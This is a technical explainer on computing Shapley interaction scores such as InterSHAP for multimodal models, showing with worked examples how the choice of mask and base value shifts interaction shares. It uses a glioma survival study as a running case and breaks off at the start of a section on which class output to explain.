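# Masking and base-value errors in Shapley interaction scores for single samples and whole datasets

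## How a Shapley interaction score is computed

A Shapley interaction score estimates how much of a machine-learning model's output comes from inputs acting together rather than separately. It is usually applied to models that read two kinds of input, or modalities, such as a tissue slide and a gene profile, or a photograph and a question about it. Accuracy alone cannot measure this interaction, because adding a second modality may improve accuracy by the same amount whether each modality brings its own evidence or there is a pattern that exists only across the two. To distinguish these cases, an analyst runs the model with some of its inputs hidden and compares the outputs. Hiding an input means replacing it with something else, and the comparison also needs a base value, which is the output with everything hidden. Both the replacement and the base value introduce error. Some of this error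 cancels over a large dataset but remains visible in single data points, and some of it never cancels.

Researchers can easily overestimate how much a model combines its inputs. *MMGist* (2026) describes a test in which five models from different providers answered questions from visual benchmarks without seeing the images. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, text alone was enough for 66.7% accuracy, so a good result on AI2D is weak evidence that a model combines the diagram with the question. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, raise a similar doubt about cancer prognosis, where researchers tend to credit the gain from a second modality to synergy without measuring it. They examined four models that predict survival with glioma, a brain tumour, from tissue slides and gene activity, and attributed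 only 3 to 5% of the output to interaction. If that is right, a simpler model would probably be enough, and a doctor could read the explanation for each modality separately.

The score they adapted is InterSHAP, which Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It expresses the interaction between modalities as a percentage of the model's behaviour. It needs no labels and does not depend on whether the model is right. Researchers now use it to argue for training methods. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, report that their method raises the share from 5.2% to 10.3% on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions with video and sound. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a higher InterSHAP value as strong evidence that a new training objective makes a model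 combine its modalities more. With shares this small, a computation error of a few percentage points would matter, at least if it affected the compared models unequally.

### Players, coalitions and masking

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees are the players, any group of them is a coalition, and a function $v$ gives the profit $v(S)$ for each coalition $S$. Suppose there are two employees, Ann and Ben. The company earns 0 with nobody at work, 40 with only Ann, 60 with only Ben, and 130 with both. Ann adds 40 if she arrives first and 130 − 60 = 70 if Ben is already there. Her Shapley value is the average over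 the two orders of arrival, 55. Ben's is the average of 60 and 90, which is 75.

For a set $N$ of $M$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of arrival, exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley values of all players add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the full payoff minus the payoff of the empty coalition (here 55 + 75 = 130). Game theorists call this property efficiency. The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that is efficient, gives equal credit to interchangeable players, gives no credit to a player who never changes the payoff, and is additive, meaning that each player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's credits in the two games.

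When the game is a model, the players are its inputs. A player can be a single feature, but scores for multimodal models usually treat each modality as one player, however many numbers it holds. In one of Wenderoth and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the two modalities are vectors of 110 and 90 numbers. Treating each vector as a player gives four coalitions, while treating each number as a player would give $2^{200}$. The count doubles with every added player, so exact computation is practical for a handful of modalities but not for pixels. Swift and colleagues needed four runs of the model for each of 575 patients, 2,300 in all, which took about three minutes on one graphics card. Treating small patches of the tissue slide as players would have taken more than 50,000 runs per patient.

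A model usually cannot run without one of its inputs because its architecture requires all of them, so the analyst must choose how to represent a missing input. Masking replaces an input with something that stands for its absence. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and all others are masked. The replacement may be a fixed value, such as an average, or the analyst may draw replacements from other data points, called the background set, and average the outputs over the draws. Wenderoth and colleagues draw theirs from the training data. The base value, $v(\emptyset)$, is the result when every input is masked. Only $v(N)$, the ordinary output for the data point, involves no masking, so with two modalities, three of the four coalition values depend on inputs that the analyst has partly or fully replaced.

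### The pairwise interaction index

Ann's 55 and Ben's 75 conceal something. Working on separate days they would earn 40 + 60 = 100, together they earn 130, and the Shapley values do not show the extra 30 as a separate item. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, start from this gap. On their account two players interact positively when the pair is worth more than the sum of its members, negatively when it is worth less, and not at all when the two amounts are equal. Other players may be around too, so the comparison has to cover every coalition that the pair could join. That leads to the Shapley interaction index:

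$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is what $i$ adds when $j$ is present, minus what $i$ adds when $j$ is absent. For Ann this is 70 − 40 = 30, and for Ben it is 90 − 60, which is also 30. The weights add up to one, so the index is a weighted average of these differences. With three modalities, the index for modalities 1 and 2 is the plain mean of two differences, one with modality 3 masked and one with it kept. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) write in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that the idea of a pairwise index is somewhat older than the 1999 paper, and they credit Grabisch and Roubens with extending it to larger groups and formulating its axioms.

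One cannot simply list this index next to the Shapley values. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out, the Shapley values already use up the whole payoff, so the interactions come on top of a total that is complete without them: 55 + 75 + 30 makes 160, and the company earned 130. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, removed the double counting. They split each interaction equally between the two members of the pair and subtract the halves from the Shapley values:

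$$\Phi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} I_{ij} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad \Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

Here $\Phi_{ii}$ is the main effect of player $i$, the part of the output credited to $i$ alone after its interactions are subtracted. Ann's main effect is 55 − 15 = 40 and Ben's is 75 − 15 = 60, which match what they earn when they work on separate days. The four entries 40, 60, 15 and 15 add up to 130, as they should.

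InterSHAP and SHAP, the Python package that grew out of Lundberg's work, both use this form. An example in SHAP's documentation fits a small decision tree to the function $2a - 3b + 2bc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are features with values near 0.5 or −0.5. For a data point at which all three are near 0.5, the term $2bc$ is 0.5. The package splits this equally, returning a matrix with 0.25 in the cell for $b$ and $c$ and 0.25 in the cell for $c$ and $b$. The pair's interaction value, meaning the part of the output that belongs to the two features jointly, is the sum of both cells, so a reader who looks up only one gets half of it. The matrix can be checked by adding up its cells. According to SHAP's reference pages, each row sums to the Shapley value of its feature, and the whole matrix sums to the model's output minus its expected value, which serves as the base value.

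### The formulas for two modalities

With only two players, no coalition exists outside the pair except the empty one, and the index shrinks to a single difference. Writing $v(1)$ for the coalition value with only modality 1 kept, and $v(1,2)$ for the ordinary output, the Shapley value of modality 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1,2) - v(2)\bigr]$$

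and its half of the interaction is

$$\Phi_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

In the subtraction $\phi_1 - \Phi_{12}$ the terms $v(1,2)$ and $v(2)$ drop out, while the halves of $v(1)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ join up. The same happens for modality 2. Putting the two halves of the interaction back together leaves three short formulas:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{main effect of modality 1} &= v(1) - v(\emptyset)\\
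\text{main effect of modality 2} &= v(2) - v(\emptyset)\\
\text{interaction value} &= v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\emptyset)
\end{aligned}$$

A main effect is what a modality adds when the other one is masked. When the three lines are added, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ cancel, and one positive copy of $v(\emptyset)$ cancels one of the two negative copies. The sum is $v(1,2) - v(\emptyset)$, so the three parts account for the whole difference between the base value and the output.

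This exact sum is an identity that holds for any four numbers, so a correct total is not evidence that the division between main effects and interaction is correct. For example, if masking makes $v(1)$ too high by 0.1, the main effect of modality 1 goes up by 0.1, the interaction value goes down by 0.1, and the total stays the same.

The base value appears in all three formulas, with a minus sign in both main effects and a plus sign in the interaction value. Grabisch and Roubens define a game so that $v(\emptyset)$ is zero. A model with all its inputs masked still produces an output, often far from zero, so an analyst has to keep the base value in the formulas. Adding the same constant to all four coalition values leaves every part unchanged, so the base value matters only relative to the other three.

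The last step turns the parts into a percentage. For one data point, the interaction share is

$$\text{interaction share} = \frac{|\text{interaction value}|}{|\text{interaction value}| + |\text{main effect of 1}| + |\text{main effect of 2}|}$$

Wenderoth and colleagues write this as a sum over the cells of the matrix, which includes both halves of the interaction, so their formula gives the same number. The share runs from 0 to 100% and is undefined when all three parts are zero, as they are for a model whose output never changes. Before this last step, the computation consists of sums and differences, and an error in a coalition value passes through at its original size. In the last step, the absolute values discard the sign of each part, and the division can turn a small error into a large one when the parts are small.

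### Exact examples

Suppose the output is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class, as in Wenderoth and colleagues' work. Each of two modalities carries an independent fair bit, and the model computes exclusive-or, outputting "yes" if exactly one bit is 1 and "no" otherwise, always with full confidence. For the data point with bits 1 and 0, the model predicts "yes" with probability 1, so $v(1,2) = 1$. Masking modality 2 replaces its bit with 0 and 1 equally often, so the model outputs "yes" in half the cases and $v(1) = 0.5$. Similarly, masking modality 1 gives $v(2) = 0.5$, and masking both gives $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$. Both main effects are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The interaction value is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the interaction share is 100%. The other three data points give identical numbers.

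Suppose the bits are the same, but the model outputs the bit in modality 1 and ignores modality 2. Masking modality 2 does not change its output, so $v(1) = v(1,2) = 1$. Without modality 1, the model is right half the time whether or not modality 2 is present, so $v(2)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ are both 0.5. The main effects are 0.5 and 0, the interaction value is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the share is 0%.

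In a model that only adds up evidence, the probability of "yes" might start at 0.5, then rise by 0.25 for each bit that is 1 and fall by 0.25 for each bit that is 0. When both bits are 1, the coalition values are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and the interaction share is 0%. But each modality's Shapley value is 0.25, the same as under exclusive-or. An analyst therefore cannot use Shapley values alone to distinguish a model that works entirely by combining the modalities from one that does not combine them at all.

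Interaction can also be negative. Suppose both modalities carry the same bit, so the data contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model answers "yes" if it finds a 1 in either place. To mask both modalities, the analyst draws a whole pair from the data. At (1, 1), either bit is enough for the full answer, and the interaction value is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a negative value as redundancy and a positive one as synergy in *shapiq*, a paper on a software package for such indices. The share drops the sign and comes out at 33%. A reader could take "33% interaction" to mean that the model needs both modalities for a third of its answer, when the figure actually reflects redundancy. At (0, 0), the same model gives the same four coalition values as exclusive-or, and hence a share of 100%.

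| Model and data point | v(1,2) | v(1) | v(2) | v(∅) | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Interaction value | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, any point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Modality 2 ignored, any point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Evidence added up, both bits 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Same bit twice, either is enough, both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |
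| Same bit twice, either is enough, both 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

Not all figures published as InterSHAP follow the formula above. Swift and colleagues use the Shapley values in place of the main effects and count only half of the interaction. Their worked example has coalition values of 1.05 for both modalities, 0.4 and 0.6 for one each, and 0 for neither. By the formula above, the main effects are 0.4 and 0.6, the interaction value is 0.05, and the share is 4.8%, but they report 2.4%. (They also print 0.6 for the second Shapley value, where their formula gives 0.625, and this hides that their three parts add up to more than the output.) For small interactions, the variant roughly halves the share. The error is larger for exclusive-or, where the two Shapley values and the half interaction are all 0.25, so the share is a third. Yet Swift and colleagues report 99.7%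 for their own exclusive-or test, which suggests that their code may differ from the formula in the paper. Until someone has checked the code, it seems unwise to compare their 3 to 5% with InterSHAP percentages from elsewhere.

An analyst can read the four coalition values for one data point, as in the table, or summarise them over many data points with one of several formulas. Other indices, such as the Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues and the Faith-Shap index of Tsai and colleagues, need the same masked outputs. For two modalities, they also give the same main effects and interaction value as the formulas above.

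## Choosing what replaces a masked input

In *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which explains models that take graphs as input, Heidari and Rabusseau describe the replacement for a masked input as part of the game's definition. On that view, two analysts who choose different replacements are scoring different games, even if they use the same model, data and formula. The analyst can replace a masked input with a fixed value, a random draw from the data, or a draw conditioned on the inputs kept. In the formulas below, $f$ is the model's output, $x$ is the data point, $x_S$ is the part of $x$ that the analyst keeps, and $\bar S$ denotes the masked inputs.

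### A fixed value

The simplest mask puts the same vector $b$ in place of the hidden inputs every time:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Replacing masked inputs with values from a fixed reference $b$ explains how the output at $x$ differs from the output at $b$. Each coalition takes one run of the model, and there is no random error, but the results depend on the choice of $b$. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They replace hidden inputs with zeros and explain the prediction for one man. His gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if the dataset codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes men as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Replacing with the mean removes the dependence on coding, but the reference person is then half male and half female. In images, replacing with a fixed colour also means that pixels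 already matching that colour can get no credit.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) points out that zero and the mean coincide when the inputs are standardised, meaning shifted and scaled so that each has a mean of zero. This is true only at the layer where the standardisation happened. If the analyst masks a later layer, zero may be far from any value the data produce there.

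Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *OperatorSHAP*, with neural networks that predict physical processes. In a heat problem, zero means no heat, so it is a sensible way to represent an absent input. But in Darcy flow, where fluid seeps through a porous material, the input is the material's permeability, and a zero makes the masked cell impermeable. They computed Shapley values for the same inputs with zeros and with each sample's own mean. The two sets of values did not agree, with a median correlation of −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for a problem about a substance that spreads while sticking to its surroundings. Their measure of how well the Shapley values reproduce the masked outputs hardly depended on the mask, so it could not have revealed the disagreement. They advise reporting the replacement with the result, and using a mean wherever zero is not an admissible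 value or contradicts the boundary conditions. They scored single inputs, not interactions, but interaction values are computed from the same kind of masked outputs.

Some models have a mask token, a placeholder for missing input. If the token appeared often enough in training, the model has learned to respond to missing information; otherwise, the token is just another arbitrary vector.

A small model shows how the choice of $b$ moves credit around. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, and take a data point with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$ from a dataset in which the means are 2 and 1. With zeros as the replacement, every coalition that lacks an input has the value 0, so

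$$v(1,2) = 6, \qquad v(1) = v(2) = v(\emptyset) = 0$$

Both main effects are 0, the interaction value is 6, and the interaction share is 100%. With the means as the replacement,

$$v(1,2) = 6, \qquad v(1) = 3 \times 1 = 3, \qquad v(2) = 2 \times 2 = 4, \qquad v(\emptyset) = 2 \times 1 = 2$$

The main effects are now 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2, the interaction value is 6 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the share is 25%.

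Neither calculation contains a mistake. Each input can be written as its replacement value plus a deviation, $x_i = b_i + d_i$, and then

$$x_1 x_2 = b_1 b_2 + b_2 d_1 + b_1 d_2 + d_1 d_2$$

The first term is the base value, the next two are the main effects, and only $d_1 d_2$ is interaction. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions for a linear function with a product term added. The product is entirely interaction only if $b$ is zero, because the deviations are then the inputs themselves. As $b$ moves towards the data point, $d_1 d_2$ shrinks faster than the other terms, because both of its factors shrink.

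### Draws from the data

Instead of committing to one reference, the analyst can average over many. Marginal masking draws the hidden inputs from the data without regard to the inputs kept:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $B$ is the background set, and the right-hand side averages the fixed-value formula over all its members. The result is the model's average output when the hidden input is overwritten with a real one chosen at random from $B$. Many papers therefore call this interventional masking, although Chen and colleagues stress that the intervention changes the numbers given to the model, not the patient or scene they describe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this method for debugging and for finding out how a model works.

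The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of draws. With 100 draws and two modalities, v(1) and v(2) take 100 runs each for every data point. The base value takes another 100, but only once, because masking both modalities removes everything specific to the data point. For the glioma study by Swift and colleagues, this comes to about 116,000 runs instead of 2,300, which would take roughly two and a half hours at the speed they report. The number of draws needed is a matter of random error, which is a separate issue from the choice of mask.

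For the product model, marginal masking gives the same result as the mean if the two inputs are independent. If they are correlated, the result depends on how the analyst masks both at once. Suppose their covariance is 0.5. Drawing whole pairs from the data gives a base value of 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, while v(1) and v(2) stay at 3 and 4. The interaction value rises from 1 to 1.5 and its share from 25% to 43%. Drawing the two inputs from different data points removes the correlation and returns the share to 25%. Both procedures ignore the values of the inputs kept, so either can be called "marginal", and a reader can't tell from that word alone which one the analyst used.

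### Systematic masking error

The typical failure of marginal masking is pairing inputs that do not belong together, such as one patient's slide with another patient's genes, or a photograph of a kitchen with a question about a horse. The model was never trained on such combinations, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but the formula still treats those outputs like any others.

In the earlier example, two modalities always carry the same bit, and 0 and 1 are equally common. Three models that output the probability of "yes" all give 1 for the pair (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). They differ only on the mixed pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. When marginal masking hides one modality, it draws that modality's bit from the data, so half of the masked inputs are mixed pairs. The table below shows the scores at the data point (1, 1), and its last row is the earlier model for which either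 bit is enough.

| Output on mixed pairs | v(1,2) | v(1) | v(2) | v(∅) | Interaction value | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |

These models give the same output on every real data point, yet their interaction shares are 100%, 0% and 33%. If a model's output on mixed pairs is a chance result of training, so is its score.

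This is systematic masking error, which remains even with unlimited draws because the masked inputs do not represent absence as intended. More draws only make the estimate of v(1) more precise, at 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Averaging over the dataset does not cancel the error either, because each of the three models has the same interaction value, including its sign, at (0, 0) as at (1, 1).

Fixed values can cause the same kind of error. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe how several blacked-out regions of an image can join into a black line, which the network may respond to as a shape. Patches in the mean colour leave grey dots, whose edges can have the same effect. They also warn against judging a mask by eye, because a replacement that looks strange to a person does not necessarily produce abnormal features in a given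 network.

### The glioma masking test

Swift and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters in a realistic case. They used data on 575 patients from two public cancer collections, 508 with lower-grade glioma and 67 with glioblastoma, the most aggressive form. During follow-up, 195 patients died. For each patient, the image network ResNet-50 turned every small patch of the tissue slide into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers averaged over the slide to get one vector. A second network compressed the activity of 12,778 genes into another vector of 2,048 numbers. The masks replaced these vectors rather than the slides or gene readings.

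They ran the test on their cross-attention model, in which each modality's vector determines how strongly the model weighs parts of the other. Given two patients, this model puts the one who dies sooner at higher risk about 81% of the time. They explained the logarithm of the predicted risk and used the same score formula (their own variant) for all three masks, so the results are comparable.

| Replacement for a hidden modality | Interaction share |
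|---|---|
| Mean vector of the dataset | 3.03% |
| Vector of a randomly chosen patient (shuffling) | 3.51% |
| Zeros | 12.13% |

Masking with zeros instead of the mean quadrupled the model's share. Under mean replacement, the four models in the study range from 3.0% to 4.8%, so changing the mask changed one model's share by five times the spread among all four. Swift and colleagues report this test for only one model, so it is unknown whether the four would rank in the same order with a different mask.

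They explain the jump by saying that zeros push the inputs off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie, and they suggest checking high interaction scores in other work for the same artefact. This is plausible because a standard ResNet-50's outputs at this stage are never negative, so a vector of zeros takes the lowest possible values and would describe a slide on which no feature appears. But under the product model, the jump could also arise without any odd behaviour from the network. Zeros are further from the typical patient than the mean is, so both deviations grow, and their product grows faster than either. The study does not separate the two explanations. One could try to do so by using a real patient whose vectors lie far from the mean as the fixed replacement. If the share rose there as well, distance would be at least part of the explanation.

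The agreement between mean masking and shuffling is reassuring, but less than it appears, because both replace the masked modality without regard to the one that is kept. Shuffling will sometimes pair a glioblastoma slide with the genes of a slow-growing tumour, and the mean vector is not any real patient's data. If the model responds oddly to mismatched modalities, both results could be wrong in the same direction.

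Another of their checks may also be falsely reassuring. They scored a model that only adds a slide score to a gene score, and found an interaction share of zero to within rounding error. This is a good test of the code, but it cannot test the choice of mask, because in an additive model any replacement, including zeros, cancels out of the interaction formula.

### Draws that fit the inputs kept

The obvious remedy for mismatched pairs is to draw only replacements that go with what is still there. Conditional masking does this:

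$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The analyst now estimates the model's expected output given only the inputs kept. If the kept input is a glioblastoma slide, the analyst fills in the missing gene values from patients with similar slides. In the example with identical bits, the mixed pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) never arise, and all three models get the same share of 33% at (1, 1).

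Such replacements are hard to find. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the dataset has exactly that height, so the average may cover only a handful of people or just that person. Analysts could accept near matches, but "near" gets harder to define as the inputs get larger. For a tissue slide, no exact match exists. Analysts therefore fit a model of the missing inputs. They can assume a normal distribution, which is fast but biased if the assumption is wrong. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye and colleagues, 2020) uses two more flexible methods. One trains a generative model to produce plausible replacements. The other trains a surrogate, a second network that learns to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs. Chen and colleagues consider the surrogate easier to train, and it needs only one run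 per coalition. A model that was itself trained with missing inputs can also estimate the conditional average directly, which is the best case for a mask token.

With only two modalities, the surrogate method is manageable. One network predicts the model's output from modality 1 alone and another from modality 2 alone, and their predictions serve as v(1) and v(2). But a poor surrogate biases the score upwards. If both networks learn nothing and always predict the average output, v(1) and v(2) equal the base value, the main effects are zero, and the share is 100% for any model. An analyst should at least check how well the surrogates predict before interpreting the score. Even then, the remaining error is hard to measure, because the true conditional average is unknown outside artificial data.

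Conditional masking has problems even with perfect estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues show that it assigns an interaction to a purely additive model whenever the model's inputs are correlated. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At the point (1, 1), the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 1$ is 0.8, so v(1) = 1.8, and by symmetry v(2) = 1.8. The output is 2 and the base value is 0, so the interaction value is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6. The share is 31%, compared with 0% under marginal masking. The −1.6 reflects overlap between the inputs, since knowing one is enough to predict most of what the other adds.

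The same thing happens in the product model. The table below uses the earlier data point and assumes normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. In every row, v(1,2) is 6.

| Replacement | v(1) | v(2) | v(∅) | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Interaction value | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Means | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
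| Marginal, whole pairs | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Conditional | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 | 18% |

One model at one data point has an interaction value anywhere from 6 to −1, and no row contains any sampling error.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Researchers have argued for years about whether to use marginal or conditional masking, mostly when assigning credit to single inputs, but the arguments also apply to interaction scores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal masking for almost all purposes. They object that conditional masking confuses association with causation, since an input can get credit for being correlated with something the model uses, even if the model never reads that input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found an example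 when studying predictions of mortality from health survey data. Conditional masking gave high importance to body mass index in a model that did not use it, because the model's inputs included arm circumference and blood pressure, which are correlated with body mass index.

Aas, Jullum and Løland, by contrast, objected to marginal masking in work on risk management. They argued that it evaluates the model at points where no data exist, and that strongly correlated inputs can then get implausibly large credit. Frye and colleagues also oppose marginal masking.

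Defenders of conditional masking can answer that crediting unused inputs is sometimes the aim. A lender that has removed gender from a model may still want to know whether the model recovers it from other inputs, and conditional masking can reveal such hidden dependencies. Defenders of marginal masking can answer that the model still has a definite output at impossible data points, and that separating correlated inputs is the only way to discover which of them the model uses. The Shapley axioms do not favor either kind of masking, since each satisfies all of them for its own game.

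Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional masking depends on the application. Marginal masking is true to the model, while conditional masking is true to the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that keeps the marginal question but allows only replacements that produce realistic combinations.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight definitions of absence on five datasets about financial and medical risk. Marginal masking was the most balanced across their measures. Conditional masking spread credit over many inputs and reacted more to small changes in the data, but they approximated it by weighting nearby data points, which may have caused some of that instability. Masking with zeros gave results that disagreed with both. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, no definition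 made decisions more accurate, but conditional explanations clearly raised the reviewers' confidence. This is a reason not to choose a mask by how convincing its explanations feel.

Marginal masking seems the better default for interaction scores. These scores are usually used to test whether a model combines its modalities, so an additive model should score zero. It does under marginal masking, but under conditional masking only if the inputs are independent, in which case the two kinds of masking coincide. The advantage of marginal masking weakens as the modalities become more predictable from each other, because more of the score then depends on combinations that never occur. In the example with identical bits, the model that outputs 0 on mixed pairs has a marginal share of 100%, but an additive model could replace it without changing any prediction on real data. Testing how well one modality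 predicts the other can therefore inform the choice of masking.

### Attempts to find a better mask

Ren and colleagues tried to learn the correct fixed replacement value instead of choosing one. They started with an example similar to the product model, the function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$, which outputs $w$ at $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$. If the replacements are 2 and 3, masking either input makes the product zero, so the whole output is one interaction of size $w$. If both replacements are 1, the same output splits into a base value of $2w$, main effects of $-4w$ and $-3w$, and an interaction of $6w$. The interaction is then six times as large, but its share of the total absolute effect, excluding the base value, falls from 100% to 46%. They concluded that a wrong replacement creates spurious patterns and that the best replacement gives the simplest explanation.

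They then measured how much of the original patterns each mask left in place and how much it added (lower is better). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, zeros scored 1.17 and means 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, zeros scored 0.66 and means 0.80. Conditional masking scored 0.38 and 0.40 on the two sets respectively, and their learned values did best on both, at 0.22 and 0.12. Zeros did worse than means on MNIST but better on CIFAR-10, so no simple fixed value is best everywhere. The success of the learned values is weaker evidence, because the method was designed to achieve roughly what the score measures. In the worked function, we know the correct replacement only because someone wrote the function in that form. A trained network has no such formula, and choosing the mask that makes patterns simplest partly determines how much interaction the analyst will find.

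Another approach keeps the same replacement but relies less on heavily masked inputs. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this for models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image. Its method, FIxLIP, treats every image patch and every piece of text as a player and keeps each one with probability $p$. It then fits main effects and pairwise interactions to the model's outputs for these masked inputs. This gives a weighted Banzhaf interaction, a relative of the Shapley index that weights coalitions differently. All masks count equally when $p = 0.5$, but raising $p$ to 0.7 means that most masks leave the majority of the image and caption visible, so the inputs stay closer to real ones.

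On 1,000 image–caption pairs, $p = 0.7$ gave more faithful explanations when up to half of the input was missing, and $p = 0.3$ did so when more than half was missing. In a test of whether the interactions link each of four objects to the right part of a composite image, scores rose slightly as masking became lighter, from 0.81 at $p = 0.3$ to 0.83 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.85 at $p = 0.7$, but remained below the 0.86 for Shapley interactions. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) has since applied the same masking game to a medical model.

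FIxLIP does not help an analyst who treats each modality as one player. There are then only four coalitions, and a base value, two main effects and one interaction reproduce their four values exactly, so the weights don't change the answer. Benefiting from lighter masking requires splitting the modalities into smaller pieces, which takes much more computation.

### Reporting a range

No mask is correct in general, so the practical check is to compute the score under two or three plausible masks and report the range. The mean and marginal draws are reasonable candidates for most multimodal models. If one modality predicts the other well, the comparison should also include a conditional estimate from surrogates, though a difference in scores may reflect overlap in the data rather than a fault in either mask. Zeros are suitable only where real data take the value zero or where the model learned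 in training to treat it as missing.

The analyst should fix the list of plausible masks before seeing any scores, because it is easy to reject a mask after it gives an unwelcome score. The report can still include the score from an implausible mask, listed separately from the range with the reason for excluding it. For the cross-attention model, the report would give a range of 3.0 to 3.5% with mean and shuffled replacements, and separately 12.1% with zeros, which lie outside the real data. Including the average coalition values for each mask also helps readers see whether v(1), v(2) or the base value changed.

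Comparing models requires scoring each one under every mask and checking whether their order stays the same. For example, the rise of about five percentage points reported for MSCR is smaller than the gap between two masks in the glioma study. The gap may be much smaller for MSCR's own models, but confirming that would require a second mask. The true score can lie outside the range of scores across masks if all the masks share an error, as the mean and shuffled vectors might, so this range is not a confidence interval. A wide range is therefore more informative than a narrow one, because it proves that the score depends on the mask, while a narrow range doesn't rule this out.

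## Setting the output to explain and its base value

After choosing a mask, the analyst must choose which model output to explain. A classifier returns a probability for every class, and the same prediction can often be expressed on more than one scale. All coalition values depend on this choice. The base value must come from the same output and masking procedure as the other coalition values, because any mismatch directly changes the interaction value.

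### A fixed class or the predicted class

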